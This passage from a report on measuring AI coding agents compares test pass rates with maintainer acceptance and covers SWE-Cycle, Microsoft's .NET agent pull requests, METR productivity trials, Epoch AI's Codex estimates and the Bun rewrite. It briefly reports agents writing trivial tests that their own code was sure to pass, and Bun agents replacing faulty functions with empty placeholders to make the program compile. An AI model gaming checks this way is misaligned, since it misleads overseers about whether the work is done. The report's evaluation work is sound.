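| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.7% | 42.9% | 70.0% | 38.0% |
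| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.7% | 39.6% | 71.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 4.3% | 15.8% | 3.3% |

Even when agents were told the requirement, 221 of the 644 working repairs (34%) violated it. GPT-5.5 gained the most from being told. GPT-5.4-mini met the requirement more often but made fewer successful repairs. He and colleagues suggest that the extra demand may have distracted agents from a simpler fix. With only one attempt per task, some of these differences could be luck.

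The researchers kept a task only if they had a natural fix that worked but broke the requirement, so the 34% doesn't estimate how often agents ignore reviewers in everyday work. They also excluded requests about naming, formatting and documentation, because these are hard to test or don't affect how the code behaves. This leaves out some of the quality problems METR found most often in its August study.

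### How reliable the reviewers are

Maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of the human patches, which shows that even an expert's decision is a noisy measurement. They were judging old code by current standards, without the discussion that had led to each change. Yet their average rating put the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable, which suggests that they mostly disagreed with the earlier decisions over details. METR assigned each patch to a single maintainer, so the study doesn't measure how often two maintainers would agree on a patch.

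METR's adjustment corrects for only one kind of error. Dividing by 0.68 allows for good patches that maintainers refused, but assumes that they never accepted a bad one. About 40% of the test-passing AI patches were accepted, which the adjustment turns into 58%. If maintainers also accept 10% of bad patches, the share q that is really acceptable satisfies

0.68q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.40

This gives a q of about 52%. Correcting for wrong acceptances would therefore make the agents look slightly worse, while a fairer comparison with human first drafts would make them look better.

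A language model applying a rubric is cheaper than a maintainer and can use the same wording every time, but it can also repeat the same mistake. Lu and colleagues try to prevent such mistakes before publishing a task. The task's author attempts to get a passing score with a lazy or incomplete solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. For some tasks, the company's researchers also attempt the work.

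Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-bench Pro, but they apply that figure to wrong acceptances in one place and to all errors in another. The figure also comes from the company's own analysis of agents' attempts. It would be more convincing to have maintainers review a random sample of agents' patches without seeing the rubric's verdicts, then count how often their decisions match the rubric's. Berndt and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish whether rubric scores reflect code quality. They plan to test whether programs that analyze code could support or partly replace the model judges.

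### Acceptance rates in live repositories

Pull requests that people submit with AI agents provide further evidence. Li and colleagues collected 456,000 of them from 61,000 repositories for the AIDev dataset and found acceptance rates of 35% to 64%, according to Gorinova and colleagues, who contrast these rates with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The two sets of percentages measure success among very different patches.

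People choose which tasks to give an agent, and may pick ones they expect it to complete. They can also discard bad attempts before anyone else sees them, or ask the agent to revise its work. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, its user discards 30 bad ones, and maintainers accept 45 of the other 70. The acceptance rate is 64%, but it would be 45% if it included all 100 attempts, as a benchmark would.

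Other differences lower the acceptance rate. Every SWE-bench task comes from a change that a project wanted and merged. A real pull request can be good and still go unmerged because someone else has already fixed the problem, the maintainers don't want the feature, or nobody has time to review it. Review standards also vary. Someone running an agent on a private hobby project may merge the result without reading it, while a large project may require approval from several people.

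These rates are more useful for tracking the same projects over time, especially alongside other outcomes. Gorinova and colleagues suggest measuring how many rounds of review changes need, how often developers later reverse them, and whether they cause failures. They consider such outcomes closer to what matters than any test, but warn that they arrive late and have many causes besides the quality of the agent.

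### The case for keeping tests as the main measure

METR points out that a set of tests, once written, can grade any number of models quickly and without further human work. Five attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified produce 2,500 patches for a single model, while the four maintainers in METR's study reviewed fewer than 350 in total. Rubrics are quick to apply but take a long time to write. At 40 hours per task, the first version of FrontierCode took at least 6,000 hours of work.

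Tests also make it easier to compare results from different years. Maintainers' standards can change, and METR expects they may shift substantially as agents write and review more code. A model judge can change whenever its developer updates it. Tests are occasionally unreliable, but otherwise the same patch should get the same grade next year if the software environment is the same.

Tests can check some of what maintainers want. SWE-Gate tests error messages and compatibility, and FrontierCode limits the size of a change and checks the agent's own tests, mostly without a judge. Designers can therefore make automatic grading stricter before they turn to opinions about style.

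The main argument against relying on tests alone is that developers train models on automatically graded tasks, which METR suggests may improve what tests can check faster than what they can't. Readers can't correct for the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance by subtracting a fixed amount, because the gap varies by project and model. In METR's March study, it ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, and GPT-5's gap was large enough to change the order of two models.

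Evaluators can estimate the gap without having maintainers review every patch. If maintainers review a random sample of 100 passing patches from a model, the standard error of the acceptance rate is at most five percentage points, or somewhat more if many patches come from the same project. Including human-written patches, as METR did, would show how strict the reviewers are. Evaluators could then keep using tests to grade every attempt and have maintainers review a new sample for each major model to estimate what share of its passing patches they would accept.

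## What isolated tasks leave out of real software work

Even a maintainer's review covers only one finished patch. Before a benchmark agent starts work, somebody has decided that the change is worth making, written the request and usually installed the software. After the agent stops, nobody has to maintain its code. These omissions tend to make benchmark tasks easier than real work. But the agent also usually has nobody to answer questions or comment on a first draft, which can make it look weaker than it would be on a team.

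### Eight things that benchmarks usually omit

| Part of the work | What usually happens in a benchmark | Why the omission may matter |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the project | The agent gets everything it needs in the instructions and code | Maintainers rely on past bugs, unwritten habits and the organization's priorities |
| Unclear requirements | Designers discard vague requests or add details | Finding out what a user needs can be much of the work |
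| Design | Tests check what the code does, not how it is organized | A poor design can work today and make every later change harder |
| Review | The agent gets a verdict only after it has finished | Contributors have to answer objections, and somebody has to spend time reading their code |
| Coordination | One agent works alone | Programmers edit the same code and depend on one another's decisions |
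| Changing environments | Little changes unless the agent changes it | Colleagues, users and outside services can alter a system during the work |
| Costly mistakes | The agent can undo most errors | Some errors, such as deleting the only copy of a file, are permanent |
| Later upkeep | The task ends with the grade | Hidden bugs and awkward designs can take months to cause trouble |

Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean information that experienced employees have but that most outside experts lack and the instructions leave out. A maintainer fixing a bug may guess its cause from similar past bugs, go straight to the right file, and know whether the organization wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR's tasks require little context, which makes them less like a maintainer's job.

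Requirements and design are closely connected. Gorinova and colleagues point out that developers ask agents to define how parts of a program will communicate, upgrade old components and choose between possible structures. In a task based on a finished pull request, most of these decisions have already been made.

A pass rate also counts all failures equally, so an agent that gives up harmlessly and one that deletes a customer's data both score zero. Few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because such tasks would make human baselines more expensive. Small risks add up in real work. An agent with a 1% chance of making an irreversible mistake on each job has only a 37% chance of finishing 100 jobs without one.

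Maintenance is especially hard to test because problems can take a long time to appear. Berndt and colleagues want future benchmarks to give insight into how an agent's changes affect a codebase over the long term. They suggest using programs to measure features of the code that matter for maintenance, but accept that these measurements wouldn't establish the long-term effects.

### How messy METR's tasks are

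To find out how much these differences matter, METR scored its HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for messiness. Two contractors and a researcher checked each task for 16 features of real work and gave it one point for each feature it had. The features include a limited resource, an environment that changes on its own, mistakes the agent can't reverse, real-time coordination, and the lack of a provided way to check an answer.

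The average task in the suite scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper, which is fairly ordinary research work, would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks even after allowing for length. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that task length left unexplained. This linear estimate can't hold for very messy tasks, because it would put the success rate on a task with a score of 15 about 95 points below that on the average task.

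On tasks that take people less than an hour, agents' success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. This is good evidence that agents were not improving only on the tidiest problems, but it provides little evidence about work that would score 9 or more for messiness.

The 8-point figure may also exaggerate the effect of messiness. Kwa and colleagues chose features they expected to make tasks harder and that seemed relevant to models' performance, so the list partly reflects the weaknesses of models at the time. They warn that adjustments based on the list may not work well for much older or newer models.

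Transcripts from 2023 to 2025 show examples of some of those weaknesses. In one task, the instructions pointed agents to a local file that explained how to use a programming interface. Even agents that eventually succeeded typically guessed at the commands first and read the file only after an error. Agents also had trouble judging their own work when they had no tests or other easy way to check it. However, a feature that makes a task harder for people can make it easier for a model, as happened when METR scrambled the file names in its document-search task.

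### Five issues from METR's own code

METR also tested agents on work that its staff needed done. It took five recent issues from one of its private repositories and split one in two because it described two separate jobs. Unlike SWE-bench Verified, this test did not require that a program could check the results. Maintainers graded each attempt by hand, giving 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it was fundamentally wrong. The table shows the average scores for three models and how long the maintainers and outside contractors took.

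| Issue | Maintainer's time (minutes) | Contractor's time (minutes) | Contractor's score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 81 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 | 113 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 | 69 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 | 93 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

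Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Issue 11 was among the simplest for the maintainers, who needed less than five minutes to write short comments in ten Python files. A contractor took more than an hour and a half, and none of the models' roughly 30 attempts fully succeeded.

The agents' results were roughly what the contractors' times would predict and much worse than the maintainers' times would. For the three issues that took maintainers five minutes, a rough calculation with the time-horizon formula predicts an average success rate of 77% from the maintainers' times and 26% from the contractors'. This uses METR's horizons for these models and a steepness of 0.86, as in the earlier example. The actual average score was 39%. With so few issues this is weak evidence, but it supports METR's advice to compare a time horizon with the work of a new employee or freelancer.

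The contractors struggled because they often didn't know the project's tools or statistical methods. The models knew these well but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase.

Maintainers also took an average of 3.5 minutes to review each attempt. If an agent gets an issue right half the time, they have to review two attempts on average to find a good one. That takes seven minutes, longer than the five they would need to fix a simple issue themselves. The same review time would be trivial for a four-hour issue, but none of the three models scored above zero on the one issue of that length.

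### Separate steps and the whole cycle

Most benchmarks based on GitHub issues give the agent software that is already installed and tests that somebody else has written. Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Cycle*, tested what happens when an agent has to do all of this itself. They took 489 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual and turned each into three separate steps:

- setting up the software so that it runs;
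- changing the code to resolve the issue;
- writing tests for the change.

When testing each step separately, the researchers supplied the rest of the work. In the full cycle, the agent got only the issue and a bare repository, and had to complete all three steps in one session. Another agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, graded the results by reading and running the code. Its verdicts matched human reviewers' verdicts on about 97% of full-cycle attempts.

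The table shows how often each model earned full marks. The "expected" column multiplies the three separate rates to show how often a model would complete all three steps if success on one were unrelated to success on the others. The researchers didn't calculate this column.

| Model | Setup | Code change | Tests | Expected for all three | Full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.1% | 40.1% | 67.3% | 21.1% | 12.3% |
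| GLM-5.1 | 73.0% | 37.8% | 60.5% | 16.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.8% | 39.7% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.3% | 34.5% | 52.1% | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 66.5% | 28.8% | 46.0% | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 45.4% | 30.9% | 33.3% | 4.7% | 4.3% |

Guan and colleagues emphasize the sharp drop in success rates from the separate steps to the full cycle. Much of this drop is expected, because a model must succeed at all three steps to complete the cycle. For GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M2.7, the full-cycle rate is close to the product of the three separate rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 scored well below that product, which suggests that combining the steps caused additional problems. The true shortfall is probably larger for every model, because a task that is easy at one step is likely to be easy at the others, which would raise the expected rate above the product.

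Combining the steps also raised some scores. GPT-5.4 went from 74% to 93% on whether its setup worked when the grader ran it, and four of the other five models improved too. Agents discovered setup mistakes when they later tried to run their code, and went back to fix them, which an agent given only the setup task has no chance to do.

The scores for running the changed code also rose, from 52% to 89% for GPT-5.4, but those figures aren't comparable. In the full cycle, the grader ran the code against the agent's own tests, or a repaired version if those were poor, and an agent's own tests may be easier to pass. The scores the grader gave from reading the code, rather than running it, were lower in the full cycle for five of the six models. Test quality also fell, and the researchers report that agents often wrote trivial tests that their own code was sure to pass.

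None of these six models was among the leaders in December 2026, so the absolute rates are out of date. The comparison is more useful because it shows two opposing effects. Errors accumulate over a whole job, but later steps can reveal earlier mistakes.

### Ten months of agent pull requests at Microsoft

Feedback mattered even more in a real project. Microsoft's .NET team described using GitHub's Copilot coding agent in the repository for the .NET runtime, the software that runs programs written in C# and related languages. The repository has about 14 million lines of text. A maintainer assigns the agent a task, and it works on a remote computer and opens a pull request.

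At first the agent had no instructions for building the software, and a firewall stopped it from downloading the components it needed, so it proposed changes that it couldn't compile or test. Maintainers merged 38.1% of the pull requests from this period, not counting any still open. After the team corrected the firewall settings and wrote instructions, the rate rose to 69%.

The team credits the preparation, not better models, but the data can't separate their effects. The later period lasted about ten months, during which the models improved and maintainers learned which jobs to assign. The early sample was also small, with only 24 agent pull requests in the first month. Still, an agent that couldn't run its own code would probably do badly. Benchmarks normally supply a working environment, so their scores can overstate how well an agent would do at a company that hasn't prepared one.

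The table compares the agent's pull requests with other people's from May 2025 to March 2026.

| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Merged, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft staff | 3,082 | 2,556 | 87.1% |
| Outside contributors | 1,411 | 1,029 | 79.7% |
| Copilot coding agent | 878 | 535 | 67.9% |

These rates don't measure relative ability, because maintainers gave the agent more limited jobs than people took on themselves, which should have raised its rate. Maintainers could also ask the agent for revisions, which a normal benchmark doesn't allow. Developers later reversed three of the agent's 535 merged changes (0.6%) and 33 of the 4,251 others (0.8%). That is reassuring about serious faults that are discovered quickly, but the numbers are small and most design problems wouldn't lead to a reversal.

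The agent was best at removing old code (84.7% merged) and adding tests (75.6%), and worse at improving speed (54.5%). One job was to change how .NET computed a checksum on Windows. The agent couldn't run Windows code at the time, and the maintainer closed the pull request after more than 20 rounds of edits. The team concluded that the agent was good at implementing clearly specified changes and relatively poor at designing solutions that affect many parts of a system.

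Another case shows how hard it is to define success. Someone opened an issue proposing that .NET reject certain unusual search patterns. The agent made the change and updated the tests that the change broke. From those tests, the maintainer realized that the old behavior was deliberate, so he closed the pull request and the issue. This counts as a failure in the merge rate, although the agent's work saved him several hours of investigation. A benchmark mined from merged fixes would exclude the case.

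In the other case, the agent correctly fixed a text-decoding bug, and maintainers merged the fix. The developer who reported the bug then found variations of it that the agent had not looked for, so the team needed a second pull request. The merge rate counts the agent's work as a success.

Agents can also move work from writing code to reviewing it. During one flight, a maintainer with only a phone used agents to start nine pull requests. He estimated that each needed 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so in a few hours he had created a full day's work for his colleagues. Three of the pull requests were still open a week later, and the team eventually merged seven of the nine.

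### Trials of whether AI saves time

Whether an agent saves time overall depends on how long people spend instructing it, waiting for it, and reviewing and repairing its work. METR measured the effect on total time in a randomized trial that ran from February to June 2025. Experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools, and the developers recorded how long it took. Random assignment should have made the two groups of tasks similar in difficulty.

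Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Bowley points out in *METR’s developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI was speeding them up. That mismatch is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much time AI saves them.

The slowdown is compatible with the benchmark scores, though it surprised people who knew them. The best model METR had measured when the trial began had a horizon of about an hour, based on how long tasks took people new to the code. The developers in the trial knew their projects, and METR's own maintainers needed only five minutes for jobs that took contractors more than an hour. An agent that succeeds at such jobs half the time may be little help to someone who can do them that quickly.

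The result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the second trial's estimates in February but warned that they were unreliable.

| Developers | When the trial began | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
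| Ten who returned | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. A larger problem was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

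This can distort the result substantially. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. All ten tasks would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no saving.

The recorded times had other problems. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some left tasks unfinished if they had to do them without AI. Others said the quality of the work, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed with and without AI. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much.

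A trial could give all developers the same tasks so that they couldn't choose which ones to include, but those tasks would be less like their own work. METR could instead assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay.

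### The effort behind changes to Codex

Researchers can study records of finished work without recruiting people to work without AI, but the records don't show how long the work would have taken without it. Epoch AI tried to estimate this for the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how many hours each merged pull request would take an experienced engineer who knew the code and had no AI tools. Epoch AI used the middle of the three estimates, then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked.

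| Period | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By the second quarter of 2026, about one working day in 12 produced changes that the models estimated would take more than 24 hours of unaided work. The growth since late 2025 is clear. The first row is less useful because it covers only 101 days and the repository was new.

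Epoch AI treats the results as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI, engineers would build less or find a simpler way instead of writing the same code by hand. If an engineer uses AI to produce in eight hours a change that would otherwise take 24, the day's work isn't necessarily three times as valuable.

The estimates are also uncertain. On the typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, although the models mostly agreed about which changes were larger. If they overestimate every change by the same factor, the levels in the table are too high but the growth is still real. The estimates could exaggerate the growth if agents had started writing longer code for the same result, because the models might count the extra length as extra work.

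### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a single, much larger job. Claude translated Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors that had caused crashes. The agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, and Sumner, who created Bun, estimated that a small team would have needed a full year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

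Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One wrote each change, two others reviewed it for faults, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice.

Agents that shared files disrupted one another's work, so Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided the agents among four copies of the repository. When he told them to make every part of the program compile, they replaced some faulty functions with empty placeholders. The tests filled the computer's disk and crashed the machine more than once. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the output and changing the agents' instructions to keep these problems from recurring.

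An ordinary benchmark would have given the agents one set of instructions and graded whatever they produced, so it would probably have recorded this job as a failure. The agents finished it with a person correcting the process. Two days after the first complete test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and the remaining files later passed. Anthropic has used the new version in its Claude Code tool since June 17, 2026, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy.

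In other respects, the rewrite was unusually well suited to agents. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and about a million automatic checks could run on both because the tests were written in a third language. Sumner also kept the old design and postponed improving it, so the agents had few open questions about what to build.

The job doesn't imply a time horizon of a year either. METR defines a long task as one that people can't easily divide, whereas much of this work was translating 1,448 files separately. Some of it did require a view of the whole program, such as untangling circular dependencies, which exposed about 16,000 compiler errors.

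The rewrite added more than a million lines of code. Sumner kept the new code close to the old partly so the team could still maintain it, and planned to make it more like ordinary Rust after release. The original tests can show whether later changes break anything, but not how much work those changes take.
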